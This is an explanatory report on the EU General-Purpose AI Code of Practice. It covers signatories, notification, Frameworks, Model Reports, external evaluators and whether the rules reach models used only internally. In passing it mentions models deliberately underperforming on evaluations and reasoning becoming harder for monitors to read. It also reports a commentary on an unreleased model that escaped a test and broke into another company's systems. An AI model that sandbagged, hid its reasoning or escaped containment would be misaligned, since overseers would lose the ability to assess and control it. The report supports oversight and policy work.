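# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a transparency regime for frontier AI companies

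## What is the Code of Practice, and whom does it bind?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Independent experts wrote the Code, and it came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to makers of the most advanced models. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and limits the most serious risks. It also agrees to submit a Model Report on each such model and to report serious incidents. These documents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the companies. The public sometimes receives shortened versions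 of some of these documents.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds every company that offers a model of the relevant kind in the EU, wherever the company is based.

### Two classes of model

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The Commission's guidelines add a rough threshold of more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) used in training, according to *EU AI Act* (2025) by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its "provider". Every provider has basic duties under Article 53 of the Act, mainly technical documentation and a policy on copyright.

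Providers of "models with systemic risk" have additional obligations. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also belongs if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office.

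Judging capabilities model by model is slow, so the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. That is a hundred times the guideline figure for general-purpose models. The provider can contest the presumption.

The 10^25 threshold fits the definition less well every year because it is fixed, while the definition moves with the frontier of AI. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter describe this problem in a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold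 a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. By then, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 obliges the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but the July 2026 text still uses 10^25.

For someone who wants to learn about the frontier through this regime, a class that is too wide is mostly a nuisance, because it still includes the leading models and the AI Office just has to pick them out of a larger group. Missing a leading model would be worse. A developer that reached the frontier with much less computation would not trigger the presumption, so someone would have to notice what the model could do before it could be included.

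### The legal duties and the voluntary route

Article 55 puts four duties on providers of models with systemic risk (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, placing it on the market (first making it available in the EU) or using it. They must keep track of serious incidents, which are events that cause certain grave harms listed in the law, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Latham & Watkins point out that releasing a model as open source does not exempt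 its provider from these duties, although it does exempt providers of ordinary general-purpose models from some of their lighter ones.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the AI Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out these duties. The Code supplies the missing detail, and Article 55 lets providers rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard, a formal technical norm, replaces it. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and let the Commission assess them. The European Commission's Q&A on the final text explains that the Code adds no duties of its own, so signing it changes only how a company proves that it complies.

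Article 55 lets providers "rely on" a code to show that they comply with the law, but it attaches the "presumption of conformity" to harmonised standards. CSET went further than this wording when it wrote that signatories gain the presumption, so that regulators would treat adherence to the Code as compliance. Latham & Watkins takes the stricter reading that the AI Office can still fine a signatory, though it will take the company's commitments into account when setting the amount.

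A signatory does gain a simpler relationship with its supervisor. The European Commission (2025) promised to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign must report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these satisfy the law, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares the measures with the Code. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

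The AI Office may still measure a company against the Code if it refuses to sign. Latham & Watkins expects the Office, for practical reasons, to look for comparable standards from such companies, and adds that holding them to the Code itself would defeat the point of a voluntary instrument. In August 2025, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

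Signing the Code still makes a difference, most of all for transparency. Article 55 does not mention a Framework, a Model Report or a published summary. Companies produce these because they signed the Code. A company that has not signed must explain its measures to the AI Office, but it does not have to produce these documents on the Code's schedule. Signatories may also withdraw at any time. Regular reporting to the AI Office therefore depends on the companies' consent, with the Office's legal powers as the fallback.

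### Drafting, approval and contents

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. According to the Commission's questions and answers, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments took part. The experts held three rounds of consultation, with over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Code was due on 2 May 2025 (Jackson 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*) but was published late, about three weeks before the duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

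On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Commentary from that summer often attributes more to the Code than this confirmation did. Latham & Watkins described the endorsed Code as having "general validity", and CSET expected the Commission to adopt it through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. The AI Act allowed this at the time, but the EU removed the option in July 2026. The reference site ai-act-law.eu still shows the old wording. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reproduces the new Article 56(6), under which the Commission assesses whether a code covers the legal duties, takes the Board's opinion into account and publishes the result. The same amending law did not change Articles 51 and 55.

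The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, and companies decide again whether to sign each updated version.

The Code has three chapters, and the first two, Transparency and Copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Transparency chapter consists mainly of a standard form covering matters such as a model's design, training data and energy use. Providers keep the form ready for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. The Copyright chapter covers the policy that providers need to respect EU copyright law. Despite the Transparency chapter's name, providers share information about dangerous capabilities mainly under the third chapter, Safety and Security, which turns the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments.

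Under that chapter, signatories have to search broadly for systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever else they find, they must always assess four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model helps to bring about an attack or an accident, for example because it lowers the barriers for people who could not otherwise obtain such a weapon.
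- Loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
- Harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

### Who has signed

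The Commission currently lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include the technology groups Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The other twelve are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", TechInformed reported, and it has to prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. For the disclosure of severe risks this partial signature is as good as a full one.

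Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, complaining that it holds back innovation and that Europe is "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Meta could have signed individual chapters, as xAI did. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), the Commission had already made clear that companies could opt out of the others when Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. Meta remains subject to the AI Act.

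Chinese developers are missing as well. TechInformed noticed their absence from the first list in August 2025, and none has joined since.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of the list's importance. An earlier version of the European Commission's page listed 28 full signatories. Eight small organisations have since dropped off and one company has joined, without any explanation on the page. Many of the remaining signatories are not at the frontier, and a provider without a model with systemic risk can choose whether to sign the safety chapter. The 21 full signatories therefore do not necessarily all have Frameworks. When the drafting chairs gave examples of the most advanced models in July 2025, they named one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which have signed in full.

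### Why forecasters of fast progress take an interest

Some forecasters think that AI could match or exceed human experts at nearly everything within a few years. Their forecasts depend heavily on the automation of AI research, which means using AI to build better AI. Researchers at an AI company think up changes to a model, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. A model that does much of this work helps the company finish the next model sooner, and the next model may do the work better still. Progress could then speed up sharply, but it could also run into other limits, such as the supply of computing power for experiments. How much these limits would slow progress is disputed.

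A company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is useful, before releasing it to customers. Governments, rival companies and the public judge the state of AI largely by what companies release, so they might learn of a jump in capability only after one or more rounds of this process. Until then, few people outside the company could react. Early warning here means that someone who can act gets the information before the gain has its main effects.

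The Code's safety chapter lists the capability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk, and its description of loss of control includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI models. Signatories must consider automated research as a possible source of risk, but it is not one of the four specified risks, so they have a good deal of judgement over how much weight to give it.

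The AI Office was not well placed to follow the automation of AI research when the Code came out. The chairs wrote in July 2025 that watching the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" there, and asked for a dedicated foresight unit. On 16 November 2026, the AI Office presented a survey of technological developments to the Advisory Forum, a body that brings in commercial and non-commercial views on the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the automation of AI research among the survey's topics.

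## What must a company tell the AI Office about a model, and when?

A signatory planning a new frontier model first notifies the Commission. It then gives the AI Office its Framework and, by the day of release, a Model Report. It also keeps more detailed records, which it hands over only if the Office asks for them. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the notification, so companies that have not signed the Code must send it too. Notifications, Frameworks and Model Reports all go through EU SEND, a secure platform for submitting documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

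### The notification

*Article 52* (European Commission) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the legal test for "high-impact capabilities", or after it learns that the model will meet it. In practice, the trigger is the 10^25 compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give only one other trigger, a separate compute threshold for companies that modify an existing high-impact model.

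Companies plan large training runs well in advance because they have to reserve the computing power. The Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate the total computing power it will use before it starts the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities from a huge collection of data. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then, and the Commission can receive the notice before the model exists. A company whose estimate falls short must keep counting the computing power it uses during training. Lawmakers wanted the AI Office to be able to anticipate models coming to market, according to recital 112 in *AI Act Documents*, an online edition of the law.

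The notification can be very short. The Commission asks for the estimated training computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and how the company estimated it. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would come out at 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. That figure indicates how much the company is investing in the model, but it is a poor guide to the model's capabilities, and the Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for them.

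A company has to explain much more if it disputes the classification by arguing in its notification that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It should then include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size, training techniques and the tools it is likely to use. So the AI Office may get only a compute figure for a model that its maker expects to lead the field, even though it gets an early capability forecast for one considered unremarkable by its maker.

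The company must keep meeting its duties while it disputes the classification. It cannot argue that its planned safeguards will make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not proof that there is none. If the Commission accepts the company's arguments, the duties end when the Commission informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

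One notification can cover many releases, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on the same pre-training run as one model. If later training makes a notified model much more capable, the company does not have to notify again, and the AI Office learns of the change through an update to the Model Report.

### The Framework

One Framework covers all of a company's models. The safety chapter, as hosted by the Future of Life Institute, allows most of the Framework to be a "high-level description" but requires some entries to be more specific.

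Companies must run lighter tests, often automated, throughout a model's development. In the Framework, they state and justify what triggers these tests, such as a certain amount of time or training computation. They also define systemic risk tiers, the levels of capability or risk they use to decide whether to go ahead with a model. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. For each tier, companies outline the safety and security measures they would need once a model reaches it. They also state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed.

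For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. This forecast is the entry that bears most directly on the pace of progress. For example, a company that has set three tiers for cyber offence, and whose best model has reached the first, might estimate a 30 per cent chance of exceeding that tier by the end of 2027 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2028. It could instead give a range of dates. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies.

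The people who make these estimates know what their company plans to train, so they have an advantage over outside forecasters. But each company sets its own tiers, so two companies' forecasts may refer to quite different capabilities. If the tiers are far apart, a model can also improve a great deal without reaching the next one. Tiers are compulsory only for the four specified risks. For other risks, a company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, and then it doesn't have to make a forecast for those risks. So a company has to forecast the automation of AI research only if it writes a tier for it, most naturally under loss of control.

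A company must reassess its Framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, considering how it expects to develop and use its models over the following year. It must do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework has become inadequate, for example because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. Every update includes a version number, a date and a changelog that explains the reasons for the changes. This lets the AI Office compare the forecasts in successive versions. If a company moves its estimate for the same tier from 2030 to 2028, the Office learns something about the pace of progress even if it distrusts both dates.

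Some Frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026. The Office told the companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. To predict how a company will behave, the Office therefore needs to know both its tiers and when it would set them aside.

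Finally, the company describes who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for this part. The company must assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. One way to comply is to meet a list of conditions in the Code, one of which is that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development (smaller firms have a simpler version).

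### The Model Report

The Model Report is a company's case for releasing a particular model. Measure 7.2 calls for a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and for the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which this justification would no longer hold. For example, a company might argue that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without an expert's help, but add that this argument would fail if the model had better tools or more computing power while running. When one of the listed conditions comes true, the company has reason to update the report. The AI Office thus gets a list of things to watch for, written by the people who know the argument's weak points best but who also have an interest in keeping the list short.

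Two of the required disclosures cover the use of AI to build AI. Under Measure 7.1, the company describes how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. Under Measure 7.3, it gives a high-level description of the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. It also describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ from its current ones in capabilities and propensities (what a model tends to do). A recital to the Code states that the Office will understand such plans as subject to change.

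Neither field requires the company to give a number, such as the share of its research code that the model writes, the hours the model saves or how much faster experiments have become. The company could arguably satisfy the wording of Measure 7.1 with a sentence saying that its engineers use the model to write and test code. That sentence would have been true of several generations of models, and the AI Office could not tell from it whether research had become 10% faster or twice as fast.

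The section on test results is much more demanding. The company must submit all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring and, where possible, how the scores compare with those of humans. It must also describe how it "elicited" the model, meaning what it did to bring out the model's full abilities. A model tested without tools or with too little time to reason can score badly and still do well in real use. The Code therefore requires companies to put at least as much effort into elicitation as a malicious user would, and to minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The report then compares the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when fully elicited.

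For each relevant evaluation, the company includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The samples let the Office see why a score is low. The model may have lacked the skill, refused the task or run into a broken tool.

Five samples are only a rough check. If a fault spoils a share p of all runs, the chance that five random samples include at least one spoiled run is 1 − (1 − p)^5. This chance is 97 per cent if half the runs are spoiled, 41 per cent if one in ten is, and about 5 per cent if one in a hundred is. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs, the Office would need about 300 samples. It can ask for a sufficiently large number, and the company must in any case include runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk. But for rare behaviour, which may be the most worrying kind, the Office must either rely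 on the company to point it out or know to ask for more samples.

Measure 7.5 concerns discoveries that matter beyond the one model. The company must include what the AI Office needs to understand whether the model materially changes the "systemic risk landscape". The Code gives four examples:

- Scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving capabilities. A scaling law is a regular relationship between a resource, such as training data or computing time, and a model's performance.
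- New architectures that make models materially more capable or cheaper to compute.
- Information about whether safeguards still work, for instance that the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, has become harder for humans to read.
- Training techniques that make it materially more efficient or feasible to distribute training.

A new scaling law or architecture can mean that progress is about to become faster or cheaper, including for other developers once they learn of it. Less readable reasoning matters because companies and outside testers use the chain of thought to notice when a model is planning something it should not. Companies are probably also least willing to share these facts, since a better architecture is a trade secret until a competitor finds it. The four items are examples, and the company decides whether a discovery is material.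 If it considers a new technique an ordinary improvement, it can leave the technique out of this part of the report.

The Code also sets no minimum length or standard for the "high-level" fields, which include the model's architecture and the six-month plan. But a recital calls for detail in proportion to the risk at each point in a model's life, so the Office has grounds to expect more from the most capable models.

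### Outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience in testing models, and they must protect confidential information. The company must give them adequate time and access. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Access includes, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because testing a model that refuses dangerous requests doesn't reveal what it could do if someone removed the refusals.

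The company must include any available reports by these evaluators in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose them. The AI Office can therefore compare the company's assessment with a second opinion. The evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings.

A company is exempt from the requirement if it searches early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and still finds no qualified evaluator. It must then explain this in the report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. How often this happens will depend on how many evaluators count as qualified and independent. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, which is not easy to apply to an evaluator the company commissions.

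The AI Office has been trying to make the standard more precise. On 15 July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its replies on 21 October 2026 and described them as its current views, which may change.

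### Exemptions and relief

Most of the lighter treatment is for models that the Code calls "similarly safe or safer". The company picks a reference model that either came out before the Code or went through a full risk assessment and has a Model Report that the AI Office has received. The company must know the reference model well. Its own models automatically meet this condition, and it can use another developer's model if it has all the necessary information, including the parameters. It then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time. The company must foresee no materially different way that harm could occur. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

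If a model passes for a given risk, the company doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company must still submit a Model Report that justifies the comparison with the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status as safe, the company has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

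The exemption does little harm to anyone who wants to follow frontier models, because it mostly suits smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, and a model that clearly outperforms its predecessors cannot qualify. The allowance for minor increases is a weak point, because the appendix does not specify whether a model that qualified in this way can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small gains could add up over several generations before a company has to bring in an outside evaluator.

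Small and medium-sized enterprises, and somewhat larger companies, may shorten their Model Reports as far as their limited capacity requires. Because this allowance depends on the company's size rather than the model's capabilities, a small company with an exceptionally capable model could use it. However, the general rule that detail should match the risk would count against a report with little detail.

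Companies may redact a Model Report where national security law requires it. The Code refers to the laws "to which Signatories are subject", which on its face includes US law as well as the laws of EU countries. Governments are most likely to restrict the results of tests on weapons or cyberattacks, which are among the results the AI Office most needs. Companies must give the Office their Framework without any redactions. They may not withhold trade secrets from the Office in either document.

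### Records kept for request

The company keeps full versions of several things that the Model Report only outlines. Measure 10.1 requires a detailed description of the model's architecture, how the model fits into larger AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety measures. The company must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after release and give them to the AI Office on request. According to the Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), they also satisfy a legal duty to keep the technical documentation listed in Section 2 of the Act's Annex XI.

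The company must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and its reasons for relying on a method as best practice or state of the art. It does not have to collect these in one place until the Office asks for them.

As Measure 10.1 is worded, the records include the lighter tests a company runs while developing a model, because the Code also counts these as evaluations. The Office could therefore ask for results months before it receives the Model Report. To do so, it would have to know when the tests take place, which it can estimate roughly from the trigger points in the Framework.

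Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first formal requests included additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

### One model's calendar

Suppose a company without a Framework learns on 1 February 2027 that a model it is planning will pass 10^25 operations, and then releases the model on 1 September. The table gives the latest date for each step.

| Latest date | Step | Rule |
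| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 February 2027 | Notify the Commission | Article 52: two weeks after learning that the model will meet the threshold |
| 15 March 2027 | Confirm the first Framework | Measure 1.1: four weeks after the notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 22 March 2027 | Give the AI Office access to the Framework | Measure 1.4: five business days after confirmation |
| 1 September 2027 | Submit the Model Report, or an interim report | Measure 7.7: by the time of release |
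| 22 September 2027 | Submit the full report, if the company began with an interim one | Measure 7.7: a delay of up to 15 business days |
| 1 March 2028 | Submit an updated Model Report | Measure 7.6: at least every six months |
| 1 September 2028 | Reassess the Framework | Measure 1.3: at least every 12 months after release |

The first date depends on the 10^25 threshold, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes as "currently under review". A higher threshold would spare some companies the notification but would hardly affect those at the frontier, whose training runs are likely to exceed it. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, according to the Commission.

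The four weeks for the Framework run from the day the company actually notifies, so a company that notifies early must also finish its Framework early. The two-week rule matters only when release follows quickly. If the company had planned to release on 22 March, it would have had to confirm the Framework by 8 March. A document is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. This definition makes little difference for a first Framework, because the four-week limit applies regardless. Later updates have no fixed limit, and the five business days begin only when management has signed off.

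For more than five months, from 22 March to 1 September, the company can train, improve and test the model without sending the AI Office any scheduled document. The company would have to report a serious incident, and the Office can ask for records, but otherwise the Office knows only what was in the notification about this model. A company that already has a Framework from an earlier model needs only to update it, so it can go from 15 February until release, about six and a half months, without sending a scheduled document.

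The company must complete the full risk assessment, including the outside evaluators' work, before release. If it opens a public call for 20 business days and then gives the evaluators 20 business days for testing, it has to start by about 7 July. By late August it will have most of what goes into the Model Report, but it doesn't have to send the report until the day of release.

For anyone hoping for early warning, the most important date is when the report is due. The company must give it to the AI Office by the time customers get the model, but need not do so earlier. The Code sets no waiting period for the Office to read the report, and the company can release the model without the Office's approval.

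The Office may not have the full report by then. To make a release easier, a company can delay the report by up to 15 business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains only the justification under Measure 7.2 and the changes to the risk landscape under Measure 7.5. The company need not send the test results, the samples, the six-month plan or the account of how it uses the model in its own research until 22 September, so for three weeks the Office would have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

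After release, the company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools. It should do this within "a reasonable amount of time". When the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed model to customers, but it then has five business days to give the Office access. If it approves the report and releases a much stronger version on 1 December 2027, the Office might not see the report until 8 December. If that version comes from the same pre-training run, the Office will not have received a new notification either.

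The update due on 1 March 2028 is required only if the model is still among the company's most capable ones on the market and its capabilities, propensities or affordances (what it has access to, such as tools) have changed since the last report. The Code does not specify when the six months begin, so a company that sent its full report on 22 September could argue that they end on 22 March.

The company can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. Suppose it plans to release a successor on 30 March 2028. It then owes no update on 1 March. If it again begins with an interim report, the full report on the successor arrives in the second half of April, about seven months after the last full report, which covered the previous model. The Code does not specify when the skipped update falls due if the successor is late.

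## Do the rules reach a model that is used only inside the company?

Most of the dates in that calendar depend on the day of release. But a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in May 2026, gives some examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it. Anthropic wrote that it had used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before deploying it. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

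Researchers call the use of a model only inside the company "internal deployment". Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers this, and no provision of the Act mentions it by name. California and New York address it more explicitly. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found that both states require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

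### What the Act means by reaching the market

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service, and to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. A system is a model together with the parts that make it usable, such as an interface or access to tools. The article mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models, and much of the dispute comes from that omission.

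"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time (Article 3(9)). Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays (Article 3(10)). "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to the organisation that will use it first or "for own use in the Union" (Article 3(11)). A company that gives its Paris office an in-house coding assistant seems to fit the last definition quite well.

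Two exemptions cover research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model, including training, before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) concerns work done with a system or model, and exempts those that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, complicate matters. Four rules in *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act bear on internal use:

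- If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
- The duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
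- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before it places them on the market.

The first and third rules support covering internal use, while the second and fourth support excluding it. Pistillo cites EU court rulings that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

### The narrow reading

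Article 55 binds only providers, and under Article 3(3) a company becomes the provider of a model by developing it, or having it developed, and placing it on the market. A company that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to anyone, so on the ordinary meaning of the words it is not that model's provider and Article 55 does not apply. This holds even if the company is the provider of another model, because the duties apply to each model separately. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

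The law firm Weil's guide for companies, *Are you a GPAI model provider*, answers "Generally, no" on whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally, provided that the use is not essential for a product or service and does not affect anyone's rights, two conditions from recital 97. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an August 2026 commentary for the think tank CEP, Küsters reaches a similar conclusion and regrets it. The commentary concerns an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. Küsters reads Article 2(8) as exempting the test and Article 55 as covering only models on the market, which leaves "no clear reporting channel" to the AI Office.

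The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the notification duty. If a company became a provider only on the day of release, no one could owe the notice that Article 52 requires before release. According to Lexis+, a legal reference service, the Commission has accepted in a question-and-answer paper that certain provider duties, including notification, relate to the development stage. "Provider" must therefore include a company that is preparing to release a model, but that still leaves out a company with no plan to release one.

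### The wide reading

One argument that the rules cover internal use relies on the model's lifecycle. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The lifecycle begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", according to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Code requires signatories to assess risks along the entire lifecycle (Measure 1.2). Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed with a model's "development" or "use" only if they find the risks acceptable, and the Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. The Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model to build other models, which suggests that internal use falls within the AI Office's remit.

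These provisions prove less than they seem to, because they describe only what a company must do for a model that the Act already covers. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says the lifecycle duties run from pre-training "once a model qualifies". Pistillo likewise warns against confusing the duties that come before a release with the question of whether the Act covers internal deployment at all. The lifecycle argument supports applying duties early to a model that is heading for release, but it can't show that the Act covers a model that will only ever be used internally. Most of the duties it moves earlier are also duties to test and decide, so they give the company more work without giving the Office any extra scheduled document.

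The argument from integration goes further, and Pistillo finds it the more persuasive of the two arguments that the rules cover internal models. Staff rarely work with a bare model, because it needs an interface, tools and permissions to write code or run experiments. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) treats even an added user interface as enough to make a model an AI system.

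When the company supplies that system to its own staff in the EU, it puts the system into service "for own use". Under the first rule in recital 97, the model inside it counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models apply.

Kwon and Casper take the same approach. Pistillo adds that without it, the Act would be inconsistent because it could cover an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model and miss one built on the company's most capable model. As an alternative, Pistillo considers stretching "placing on the market" to include use in the company's own business, but concedes that this would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

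The rule that treats an integrated model as placed on the market is in a recital, but Article 2(1)(a) does not mention "putting into service" for models. A court could decide that the recital adds a rule that the article does not contain.

The exemption for purely internal processes is another obstacle, and the sentence after it, on models with systemic risk, has two possible readings. Either "always" means that these models cannot use the exemption, or "relevant obligations" means only those that apply once a model is on the market. If the exemption is still available, the company must show that its internal use is not essential for a product. It has a fair claim if its engineers could manage without the model. That claim weakens as the company gives the model more of the work on its next product, so the exemption would cover fewer cases as AI research becomes more automated.

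Geography may matter more in practice. Own use has to take place "in the Union", so an American company might avoid the rules by keeping a model away from its European staff. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, which might include research results that a company shares with a European office. But that provision concerns systems, and it would take a further argument to show that the model has reached the EU market. Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear.

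The exemption for scientific research is probably less of a problem for the wide reading. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development is product-oriented. Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law based on the scale and purpose of the work. A small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault would count as science, but a system that finds better ways to use the company's chips would not. The line is blurry because a basic discovery may end up in the next product, and because EU data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work.

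### The Commission's position

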